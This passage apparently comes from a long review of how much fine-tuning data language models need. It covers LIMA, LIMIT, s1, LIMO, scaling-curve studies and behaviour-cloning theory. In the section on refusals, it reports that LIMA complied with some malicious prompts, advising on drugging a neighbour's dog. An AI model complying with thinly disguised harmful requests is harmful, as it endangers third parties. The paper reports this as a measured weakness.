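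The workers were told to imagine that they had asked the question themselves and to choose the answer that satisfied them best. A worker who doesn't know the subject can be satisfied by a confident mistake, so the test is reasonable evidence that people liked how LIMA wrote and weaker evidence that its answers were right. The competing assistants also all dated from one month in 2023. Assistants have improved greatly since then, so LIMA would be unlikely to reach 43 per cent against a current one.

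A comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative about quantity, because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same base model as LIMA. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca's training set had 52,000 examples. But an older OpenAI model had written Alpaca's answers, so the two sets differed in quality and style as well as size. The result shows that a thousand good examples can work better than 52,000 others, but not how well 52,000 examples of LIMA's quality would have worked.

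Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses against the requirements of the prompt. They rated 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 as failures. Most of these prompts were related to an example in the training data, so they put together a set of 20 that were not. Of the responses to those, 9 were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. The failure rate was 20 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the original 50, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be due to chance.

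The count of 1,000 leaves out a small amount of human feedback, which was used to choose the final version of LIMA rather than to train it. LIMA's responses, like InstructGPT's, kept improving after its loss on held-out text had begun to rise. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, by judging responses to 50 prompts they had set aside.

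### LIMA's tests of diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used at least 2,000 examples because training with 1,000 had been less stable, which suggests that a smaller base model needs more than 1,000. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 6.

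To test the effect of quality, the researchers compared training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples that had passed their filters with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. To test the effect of diversity, they compared filtered Stack Exchange data with wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange did significantly better. They note that the two sites differ in other ways too, so diversity may not be the whole reason.

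LIMA repeatedly doubled the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the starting amount, and the scores did not improve. Many readers consider this the paper's most important result because it directly tests whether more data helps.

The scale that ChatGPT applied makes the result harder to interpret. A response earned a 5 if it was clear, complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organised. To earn a 6, it also had to be easy to follow, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six descriptions requires the response to be true. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a model learns format quickly, so scores on a scale that gives its top mark for format will level off early. Scores would level off the same way if the model kept improving in ways the scale didn't measure. The additional data also came only from Stack Exchange. A model trained on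 2,000 Stack Exchange answers would probably learn little more about the site's style from the next 30,000, but might learn something from 30,000 examples of other kinds of work. Other experiments, with different data and tests, find continued gains.

### Thirty dialogues and thirteen refusals

All of LIMA's original examples were single exchanges, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model could hold a conversation. It did better than one might expect and referred back to what the user had said earlier, but in 6 of 10 conversations it failed to follow a request within three turns. They then added 30 dialogues to the training set, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and fine-tuned the base model again on the enlarged set.

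Adding thirty dialogues to the training raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The new version was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three. The turns within a conversation depend on one another, so this is closer to a sample of ten than of forty. Even so, the change is too large to be chance. It is perhaps the best evidence in the paper for the hypothesis, because thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model what a conversation is.

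The same result also shows that the first thousand examples weren't enough. They left out a behaviour that any user would expect, and the model was bad at it until somebody noticed and wrote examples. LIMA was also inconsistent at handling requests for a particular structure, such as a marketing plan with five named parts, until the team added six examples with formatting constraints. It could then write the marketing plan, although no example contained one. Each fix needed few examples, but if every behaviour needs its own six or thirty, the total depends on how many behaviours people want and how many failures the developer finds.

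Refusals improved less. The training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with responses that fully or partly declined and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With so few malicious prompts, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. LIMA tended to respond unsafely when the user didn't state the malicious intent openly. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, it recommended an antihistamine and explained the dosage.

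No developer would release an assistant that complies with four in ten malicious requests. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. Another hundred well-chosen refusals might have closed most of the gap, but we can't tell because the researchers never varied the number of safety examples. Developers also have more reason to worry about the worst answer in ten thousand than about the average one, and a test with 30 prompts is too small to find it.

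### A second kind of test

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, graded the same models in two ways, which is a check on whether LIMA's results depend on who does the grading. They used MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open models that the company MosaicML had pretrained on about a trillion tokens each. They fine-tuned them on LIMA's examples (leaving out the dialogues) and on two of MosaicML's own instruction sets, Instruct-v1 and Instruct-v3. These sets hold 59,300 and 56,200 examples, mostly short factual questions, reading comprehension and similar tasks.

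One evaluation used 34 benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, language, symbolic problems and reading comprehension. In the other, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

On the benchmarks, training on LIMA's data improved both base models, but they still scored lower than the models trained on the Instruct sets. GPT-4 reversed this ranking, preferring the LIMA version of the 30B model to the version trained on all 56,200 Instruct examples 60.7 per cent of the time. The two evaluations therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a thousand examples can match fifty thousand.

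Jha and colleagues then trained on random subsets of the Instruct data. The 30B model reached the same benchmark average with 1,000 examples as with the full 56,200, while the 7B model needed 5,000 to match its full-data average. On these benchmarks, a small random sample of the right kind of task was enough, without careful selection. Jha and colleagues concluded that a dataset's composition, not its size, determines performance.

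Their results are more mixed than that. GPT-4 preferred the 30B model trained on LIMA to the one trained on 1,000 Instruct examples in 79.5 per cent of comparisons, and to the one trained on the full Instruct set in 60.7 per cent. More data of the same kind therefore seems to have improved the open-ended answers, although the benchmarks showed no clear difference between the two Instruct models. For the 7B model the corresponding figures were 45.3 and 40.9 per cent, a much smaller difference. Jha and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of either gap may be luck.

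Mixing the two kinds of data worked well on both tests. The 30B model trained on LIMA's examples plus 1,000 from Instruct-v3 came close to the full Instruct model on the benchmarks. In GPT-4's comparisons, it beat the pure LIMA version 46.7 per cent of the time, near parity. The 7B model trained on LIMA's examples plus 5,000 from Instruct-v1 beat the pure LIMA version 65.1 per cent of the time. So LIMA's thousand examples alone were not enough for the smaller model, even on the test that favoured them. This fits the instability that Zhou and colleagues saw at the same size.

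As a judge, GPT-4 tends to favor long, confident answers with bullet points, and the LIMA models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. Jha and colleagues didn't measure how much length explained GPT-4's choices, and they made it pick a winner even when two responses were equally good. But when they repeated the comparison on 300 prompts from the Instruct-v3 test set, which gave the LIMA models no built-in advantage, GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models.

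### s1: a thousand worked solutions

In two papers from early 2025, researchers argue that difficult mathematics doesn't need far more examples than LIMA used for helpful prose. In both, they fine-tuned models on long worked solutions, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again before giving its answer.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mainly competition mathematics, with some science, law and logic. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a solution to each. The researchers removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two smaller models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they drew 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

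They tested it on 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original model and for versions trained on different selections from the pool.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
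| None (original model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On MATH500, any thousand examples produced most of the gain. On AIME, careful selection seems to matter a lot, but the test has only 30 problems, and the scores correspond to 8, 11, 8, 15 and 16 correct answers. The full pool beat the chosen thousand by one problem. Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval for that difference, from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool. Their statement that 59 times as much data brings no substantial gain is therefore true of the scores they measured, but the interval would also be compatible with a gain of ten or fifteen points.

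Part of s1's best score came from a technique that involves no training. A reasoning model produces a marker when it finishes its working and is about to give the answer. The researchers suppressed this marker and added the word "Wait", which made the model keep reasoning and often correct a mistake. With this technique, s1 scored 56.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 44.6 per cent for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored 59.6 per cent and o1-preview scored 73.3 per cent.

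Training on a thousand examples did not match the best result from imitation alone. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. The teacher was also different, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score. The choice of teacher seems to matter a good deal. Of two models trained on 17,000 examples each, Bespoke-32B, which learned from R1, scored 63.3 per cent, while Sky-T1, which learned from an earlier Qwen reasoning model, scored 43.3 per cent, below s1.

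The s1 team later trained its s1.1 models at the same small scale, using solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, and describes them as better than the original. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists s1.1 at several sizes of Qwen model. This extends the finding to other model sizes, but not to models with a different pretraining history.

Very little of this data would require a developer to pay people for writing. People had already written the questions, mostly for examinations and contests, and Gemini, which had itself been trained on an undisclosed amount of human data, wrote the solutions for the model to imitate. The 1,000 examples were selected from 59,000 solutions, a number that a developer can afford when a model writes them but that would be impractical to pay people to write.

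Many of the solutions were also wrong. When the researchers had a model grade all 1,000, it marked only 53.6 per cent correct. They kept the rest because they wanted to teach a way of working more than a set of answers. So many errors would have been a serious problem if the model had been learning mathematics from the solutions. Its large improvement therefore supports the view that it was learning to work at length and check itself, using mathematics it already knew.

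### LIMO and the role of earlier training

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reached similar scores with 817 examples, achieving 57.1 per cent on AIME and 94.8 per cent on MATH. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5 and 59.2 per cent. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then tested stronger models, including R1, on the rest and kept only the problems that these models often failed to solve. They used official solutions where these existed and supplemented them with solutions from other sources, so the 817 examples can't all be counted as answers that people wrote for the project.

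The striking contrast with the earlier models isn't a clean test of quantity, because the kind of example changed along with the number. Ye and colleagues attribute their success partly to detailed solutions that lead the model to reason at length.

Their explanation is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to reasoning. They argue that if pretraining has covered a subject thoroughly and the model has room to reason at length, a few good solutions are enough to show it how to use what it knows. The number of examples needed would then depend on how complete the model's knowledge is, and hardly at all on how difficult the task is. They note that Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, more than all the text used to train Llama 2. That would explain why a thousand examples were enough in 2025, when a hundred thousand had not been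 enough for older models.

The s1 team offers the same explanation, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later work by one of its members, states that the reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions. That model solved 84 per cent of the MATH500 problems before s1's training began, so the ability was already there, but we can't determine from the experiment how much of it came from pretraining and how much from Alibaba's post-training. LIMA avoids this problem because it started from a LLaMA model that had only been pretrained.

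If Ye and colleagues are right, small training sets should work less well where the pretraining data contains little relevant text. Solaiman and Dennison had the same worry about values in 2021. They suspected that GPT-3 was extrapolating from pretraining passages that already expressed the positions they wanted, and they warned that PALMS might work less well for cultures that rarely appear in that data. Their eighty answers were in American English and covered norms that American writers often discuss, which is probably close to the easiest case.

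## Experiments that vary the number of examples

LIMA's 1,000 examples produced a better model than Alpaca's 52,000, but the two sets differed in much more than size. A cleaner way to study quantity is to fine-tune a fresh copy of one base model on each of several training sets of increasing size, then give every copy the same test. Ideally the sets are nested, so that a set of 1,000 contains the whole set of 100 and differs from it only by the extra 900 examples.

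Even in this design, "more data" can mean several things. If every copy makes the same number of passes through its set, the copies with more examples also get more training steps. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that held the number of steps fixed while training models on long worked solutions. When the solutions came from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on 6,400 of them once gave an average accuracy of 10.6 per cent, while training on 400 of them 16 times gave 26.1 per cent. Some of the apparent need for more examples may therefore be a need for more training, although the benefit of repetition faded after about 32 to 64 passes. A researcher can also enlarge a set by adding new prompts or by adding more responses to the same prompts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes seven training sets, from 36,000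 to 2.2 million examples, built to separate the effects of the two.

### Chat scores and mathematics scores

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, measured how chat, mathematics and programming skills each changed with the amount of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on different fractions of a dataset for each skill. They tested chat with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks the model's answers out of ten, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school word problems that a program can mark.

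| Share of dataset | Chat examples | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 33B | Mathematics examples | GSM8K, 7B (%) | GSM8K, 33B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 336 | 4.00 | 2.30 | 430 | 12.7 | 29.2 |
| 1/64 | 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.99 | 1,720 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| 1/16 | 5,378 | 5.61 | 6.17 | 6,883 | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| 1/4 | 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.66 | 27,535 | 43.4 | 56.1 |
| All | 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.63 | 110,142 | 49.1 | 57.9 |

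How soon a skill stops improving with more examples seems to depend on the base model as well as the skill. Dong and colleagues conclude that general chat ability levels off after roughly a thousand examples while mathematics keeps improving. The 33B model's chat results fit this description, with 85 per cent of the total gain made by 1,344 examples. The 7B model had made only 59 per cent of its gain in chat by then, so "levels off" is too strong for it. The 33B model's progress in mathematics also slowed sharply. It gained 25 points between 430 and 6,883 examples, but only 3 more from the next 103,000.

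Neither curve measures human demonstrations. ChatGPT and other chatbots wrote the chat responses, and models generated many of the 110,142 mathematics examples, which are solutions to only about 7,500 different questions.

The programming curve was irregular for the smaller models. The 7B model solved 12.2 per cent of the 164 test problems after 1,251 examples and 11.6 per cent after 5,005, a drop of one problem.

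Dong and colleagues also trained on all three datasets together. When they used 1/256 of each dataset, mixing raised the 33B model's GSM8K score from 29.2 per cent, with the mathematics examples alone, to 36.5 per cent. When they used the full datasets, mixing lowered the model's chat score from 6.63 to 6.07 and its programming score from 26.8 to 18.9 per cent. A developer therefore can't work out how much data a general assistant needs by adding up the amounts each skill needs on its own.

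### Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used the same kind of design to challenge LIMA's explanation. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until a dataset ran out. The tasks were math (GSM8K), programming, "multihop" questions (which take several steps of factual reasoning), and instructions with checkable constraints. For instruction following, they compared training on Conifer, whose prompts contain many constraints, with training on Dolly, whose prompts are mostly plain questions.

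They fitted each curve with

$$P = aD^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the percentage correct, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve. The table gives the constants for Llama 3 8B. The last column is my arithmetic.

| Task | Largest set | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy multiplied by, with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,500 | 19.47 | 7.66 | 1.35 |
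| Multihop questions | 2,700 | 11.54 | 7.77 | 1.34 |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 5,000 | 31.06 | 11.90 | 1.21 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 15,000 | 30.94 | 21.12 | 1.12 |
| Programming | 10,000 | 27.14 | 23.43 | 1.10 |

For mathematics, the formula gives about 36 per cent at 100 examples, 48 at 1,000 and 62 at 7,500, so stopping at 1,000 instead of 7,500 would lose 14 points. For programming, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds only about 4 points, which many people would call a plateau.

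The formula summarises the range they tested and shouldn't be extrapolated much further. It implies that a model with no fine-tuning gets nothing right, and that Llama 3 8B would exceed 100 per cent accuracy on mathematics at about 280,000 examples. With so few training sizes, it's also hard to tell a power law from a logarithm. The fitted constants don't consistently support Raghavendra and colleagues' suggestion that larger models improve at an increasing rate as data grows. In the fits that compare model sizes on mathematics, ten times the data multiplies accuracy by 1.37 for Llama 3 8B and by 1.29 for the 70B version.

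The choice of metric can reverse the result. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA version got 14.7 per cent right and the GSM8K version 46.5 per cent. They then used GPT-4o, with LIMA's own judging prompt, to compare the two versions' answers to the same test questions. It rated the LIMA version's answers better 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24 per cent. Someone who looked only at these preferences would have concluded that there was nothing left to learn from mathematics examples. Preference isn't always misleading, though. On multihop questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model by 57 per cent to 20.

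### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

To see what the models learned from additional examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama 3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples for mathematics and multihop questions. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and checked the mathematics answers for arithmetic errors as well. One answer could contain several kinds of error. Formatting improved mostly within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set.

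This is good evidence that a model picks up a required layout quickly, and it agrees with LIMA's results from six formatting examples and thirty dialogues. The accompanying correlations are weaker evidence. For the 8B model, the $r^2$ (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) between total mistakes and reasoning errors was 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in multihop questions. For formatting errors, the values were 0.93 and 0.83. The error counts are more informative than the difference between 0.93 and 0.98, because each figure rests on four training sizes and any two quantities that both fall as training grows will correlate strongly. The researchers also looked for errors only in wrong answers, so all the error counts tend to shrink as the model gets more questions right.

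In a separate experiment, they tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, then trained both the base model and a version that had already practised multihop questions on older material. On direct questions about the events, the base model got 65 per cent right and the practised model got 81 per cent. On questions that needed one more step, such as naming the father of a singer in the news, they got 37 and 55 per cent. Both models therefore learned some facts that pretraining could not have supplied. Besides reasoning better, the practised model had the advantage of having already trained on the answer format used in the new examples.

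### How a power law can look like a plateau

Suppose that a model's error rate on some skill follows

$$\text{error} = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. (Here a larger $b$ means faster improvement, the opposite of its role in the formula for $P$.) To halve the error, the developer must multiply $N$ by $2^{1/b}$. If $b = 0.5$, that is 4 times as many examples. If $b = 0.1$, it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 times as many.

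Take two skills that both have a 50 per cent error rate after ten examples:

| Examples | Error if $b = 0.5$ | Error if $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 20% |

With $b = 0.5$, the skill appears fully learned at 1,000 examples. Quadrupling the data would reduce the error from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and a test with 300 prompts, the number LIMA used, couldn't reliably detect the difference. With $b = 0.1$, the error is still 20 per cent at 100,000 examples, and halving it again would take about 102 million. Neither curve levels off. With $b = 0.5$, the remaining errors are too rare for an ordinary test to find, though they could still matter a lot if the skill were refusing to help with a poisoning.

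The slow exponent is realistic. The GSM8K error of Dong and colleagues' 7B model fell from 87 to 51 per cent as the number of training solutions rose from 430 to 110,142, which gives $b \approx 0.1$. The 33B model's scores give about the same value. At that rate, halving the 7B model's remaining error would take over a hundred million solutions of the same kind, so a developer would do much better to look for a stronger base model.

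### A formula that includes pretraining

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, put the base model into the formula. They pretrained their own models, with 1 to 16 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to translate or summarise. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference text a higher probability. The results fitted

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(X, D_f) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D_f^{\beta}} + E,$$

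where $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $X$ is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining data. $E$ is a floor that more data can't lower, so a curve can flatten because it has nearly reached $E$ or because $\beta$ is small. An experiment with only a few training sizes often can't separate these.

For English–German translation, with every parameter trained, $\beta$ was 0.15, so doubling the fine-tuning data removes about 10 per cent of the loss above the floor. Doubling the pretraining data removes about 14 per cent ($\alpha = 0.21$), and doubling the model's size about 30 per cent ($\alpha = 0.52$). Per token, though, fine-tuning data reduced the loss more than pretraining data, because doubling the fine-tuning set meant adding perhaps a million sentence pairs, while doubling the pretraining set meant adding around a hundred billion tokens. However, only the sentence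 pairs have to be produced by translators.

Across the three tasks, $\beta$ ranged from 0.087 to 0.15 when the researchers trained the whole model. It ranged from 0.015 to 0.081 with two methods that freeze the model and train a small number of added parameters. A flat curve may therefore result partly from the training method. The two methods suited sets of a few thousand examples, while full training suited sets in the millions.

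Zhang and colleagues warn that their formula has no theoretical basis and may not extend to open-ended writing. Translation and summarisation also have reference answers, which most requests to an assistant don't have, so I wouldn't use these exponents to decide how many training examples an assistant needs.

### Larger sets and newer models

Raghavendra and colleagues stopped at about 10,000 examples, but several projects have used far more. The largest test on a general assistant is in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which compared training on its full set of 939,344 demonstrations with training on smaller samples drawn from the same mixture of sources. The average score kept rising up to the full set, with large gains on GSM8K, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell as the set grew. The team stopped there to save its other prompts for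 preference training.

Small changes in an average like this can come from the random seed alone. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds, the 8B model's average varied only between 59.8 and 60.1, but the 70B model's varied between 70.0 and 72.6.

They also removed one part of the 8B model's training set at a time. Without the mathematics data, roughly 334,000 examples, the GSM8K score dropped from 76.2 to 64.1 per cent, and most other scores barely changed. Without the safety data, about 111,000 examples, the safety average dropped from 93.1 to 74.7. The safety data clearly had an effect that the other 800,000 or so examples didn't, but because the experiment only compared using all of it with using none, we can't tell whether 1,000 safety examples would have done nearly as well.

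*EvoLM* (2025) extends the range to 400,000 examples, using a base model with a billion parameters and a single pass through the data. Scores on tasks like those in the training set rose with every increase in the number of examples from 50,000 upwards. The benefit of adding reinforcement learning afterwards shrank as the number of examples grew, so the two kinds of training were partly substitutes.

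Long tasks also seem to need a lot of data. *SWE-Master* (2026) covers models that fix software bugs over about a hundred steps. The model resolved 6.2 per cent of the problems with no demonstrations and 57.8 per cent with 60,000. The gains were roughly logarithmic and began to taper off after 48,000 demonstrations.

Narrower tasks can need far less data. *SFT-TA* (2025) reports that a model's win rate at finding themes in interview-style data improved little after about 300 examples. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), Qwen3-8B made most of its gains on an information-extraction task with a quarter of the training data.

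Scores can jump suddenly as examples are added. *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret physical fields, reports a score of 1.7 after 450 examples and 4.1 after 900, then 45.9 after 2,250 and 47.7 after 4,500. Anyone who had stopped at 900 would have concluded that fine-tuning didn't work. Going from 2,250 to 4,500 examples also raised scores on the kinds of task in the training set from 52.6 to 58.2, but lowered them on other kinds from 25.8 to 16.2.

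### Why both sets of results can hold

Most of the apparent conflict with LIMA arises because the two evaluations measure different things. LIMA's judges mainly rewarded answers that people would like to receive, which a model learns to write from few examples. GSM8K measures whether the final number is correct, and the same evidence suggests that a model needs more examples to improve at that.

The kind of example added also matters. Zhou and colleagues saw no improvement when they increased their data sixteenfold, but all of that data came from Stack Exchange. Lambert and colleagues' larger samples contained more of every kind of example, including chat, algebra and refusals, so each increase had a better chance of covering something new. They saw the same contrast in their preference data. Performance rose with the number of different prompts, but expanding 64,000 comparisons to 383,000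 by pairing up more responses to the same prompts left the average score about the same.

The s1 and LIMO experiments are harder to reconcile with the rising curves, because they measured accuracy in mathematics and still needed only about a thousand examples. The base model is probably the main reason. The model that s1 started from had only 16 points left to gain on MATH500, and s1 gained 9 of them, whereas Llama 3 8B had much more to gain on GSM8K. Lambert and colleagues trained three models on the same full set of demonstrations, and the results depended heavily on the starting model. On the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B reached 31.5 per cent, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 49.4, and a version of Qwen with additional mathematics in its pretraining reached 56.4.

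### What the hypothesis predicts

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". One claim they attribute to it is that a few examples can saturate performance on a task. A defender can reply that Zhou and colleagues claimed only that a small set should be enough, and that a set can be enough even if more examples would improve performance further.

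I think the reply is fair but limited. The hypothesis is mainly about where an ability comes from, and a rising curve can't show that. Training on seven thousand worked solutions might teach a model to reason, or it might make the model more reliable at reasoning it picked up in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for the second reading when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

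But this reply can easily make the hypothesis untestable. If every gain from fine-tuning counts as better use of an ability the model already had, no experiment that varies the number of examples could count against the hypothesis. To keep it testable, its defenders would have to specify in advance what the base model can already do. One way would be to let the base model attempt each problem a thousand times. If fine-tuning only improves reliability, nearly all the problems that the fine-tuned model newly solves should be ones that the base model had solved at least occasionally. Another way, from more recent theory, is to measure the length of the shortest program that gets the same performance out of the base model.

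Defenders could also fall back on the narrower claim that a small set of examples is enough for tone and format. This claim is testable, and the formatting results support it. But it would be much less useful to a developer, because it gives no reason to expect that a thousand examples will make the model's answers correct or its refusals dependable.

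## Theory and measurements of why few examples can be enough

A thousand examples can clearly change how a model behaves, but it is less clear why so few are enough. The classic theory of learning from demonstrations suggests that a model should need many examples, especially to learn to give long answers.

### How copying errors add up

A learner trained by behaviour cloning sees only the situations the expert got into. Recordings of a careful driver, for instance, contain no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. A small mistake can put the learner in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this could worsen the learner's performance.

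Suppose that a task takes $T$ steps and that each step done properly earns one point. As long as the learner is still on the expert's path, it makes a mistake at each step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins everything after it. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

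With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10 points out of 100, and the sum itself is about 5. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be $\varepsilon T$, or 0.1 points, so a small error rate can do 50 to 100 times as much damage as one would expect.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this worst case can arise even in a problem with only three possible states, so a better proof can't remove the square. In the standard analysis, $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, but doesn't shrink as the demonstrations get longer, so the loss is proportional to $T^2/n$. For a language model, each step is a token, so keeping the loss the same for answers ten times as long would take a hundred times as many demonstrations. By this analysis, the long worked solutions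 in s1 should have needed far more than a thousand examples.

One remedy is to have the expert correct the learner in the situations the learner actually reaches. If a single mistake is easy to recover from, the loss then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. But the expert has to be available throughout training, which for a language model would mean paying people to correct its drafts as it writes them.

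### Conditions under which length stops mattering

Foster and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning can often avoid the penalty without this extra help. Call a complete rule for choosing the next action a policy. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The loss is how far the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's, $R$ is the largest total reward for the task, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. The result depends on four conditions.

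| Condition | What it assumes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | The learner trains on the probability it gives each demonstrated action, as in SFT | Counting mistakes instead can bring back a factor of $T$ |
| Expert within reach | Some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert | The guarantee gets weaker as the mismatch grows |
| Shared parameters | The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ can grow in proportion to $T$ |
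| Fixed total reward | The task is worth the same however long it takes, like an answer with a single grade | $R$ can grow in proportion to $T$ |

The proof compares whole paths instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in the same situation, so mistakes can be counted along either path. The loss can't exceed $R$ times the probability that they disagree anywhere. In the example above, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 has a 9.5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. If the whole answer gets a single grade between 0 and 1, the expected loss is therefore at most 0.095.

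The log loss suits this approach because the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole demonstration. So a given number of demonstrations limits the chance of any mistake, however long the demonstrations are. This is plausible because longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that performance stayed the same or improved slightly as the task got longer. In a simplified experiment with text, length made little difference, though the results were less tidy.

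People don't always act the same way in the same situation, and two contractors will answer the same prompt in different words. When the expert's behavior varies like this, the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Length still doesn't matter if the total reward is fixed, but a quadratic dependence on length can return if every step earns its own reward. The harm depends on how much the expert's choices affect the result, so it may be large when the choice is between two ways to start a proof, but there is none when the choice is between two equally good phrasings.

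The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the number of possible policies. With a million policies and $R = 1$, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. For a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the same formula gives about 6 trillion demonstrations. The formula treats every setting of the parameters alike, but fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that is already close to some kinds of behaviour and far from others. Any explanation of why a thousand examples can be enough has to account for that starting point.

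### The selection argument

Pretraining text contains many kinds of writing, including advertisements, quarrels, exam papers and patient answers to strangers' questions. A base model must be able to continue all of them, so it can already answer questions helpfully, even if the probability that it does so is very small. On this view, the demonstrations only have to raise that probability, not teach the model how to answer.

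Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how many examples alignment-style training needs. Each example multiplies the odds of a behaviour by how many times more probable the example is under that behaviour than under the alternatives. If the odds start at a million to one against helpful answering, and each example multiplies the odds in its favour by ten, six examples make the odds even.

| Examples | Odds for helpful answering | Probability |
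|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
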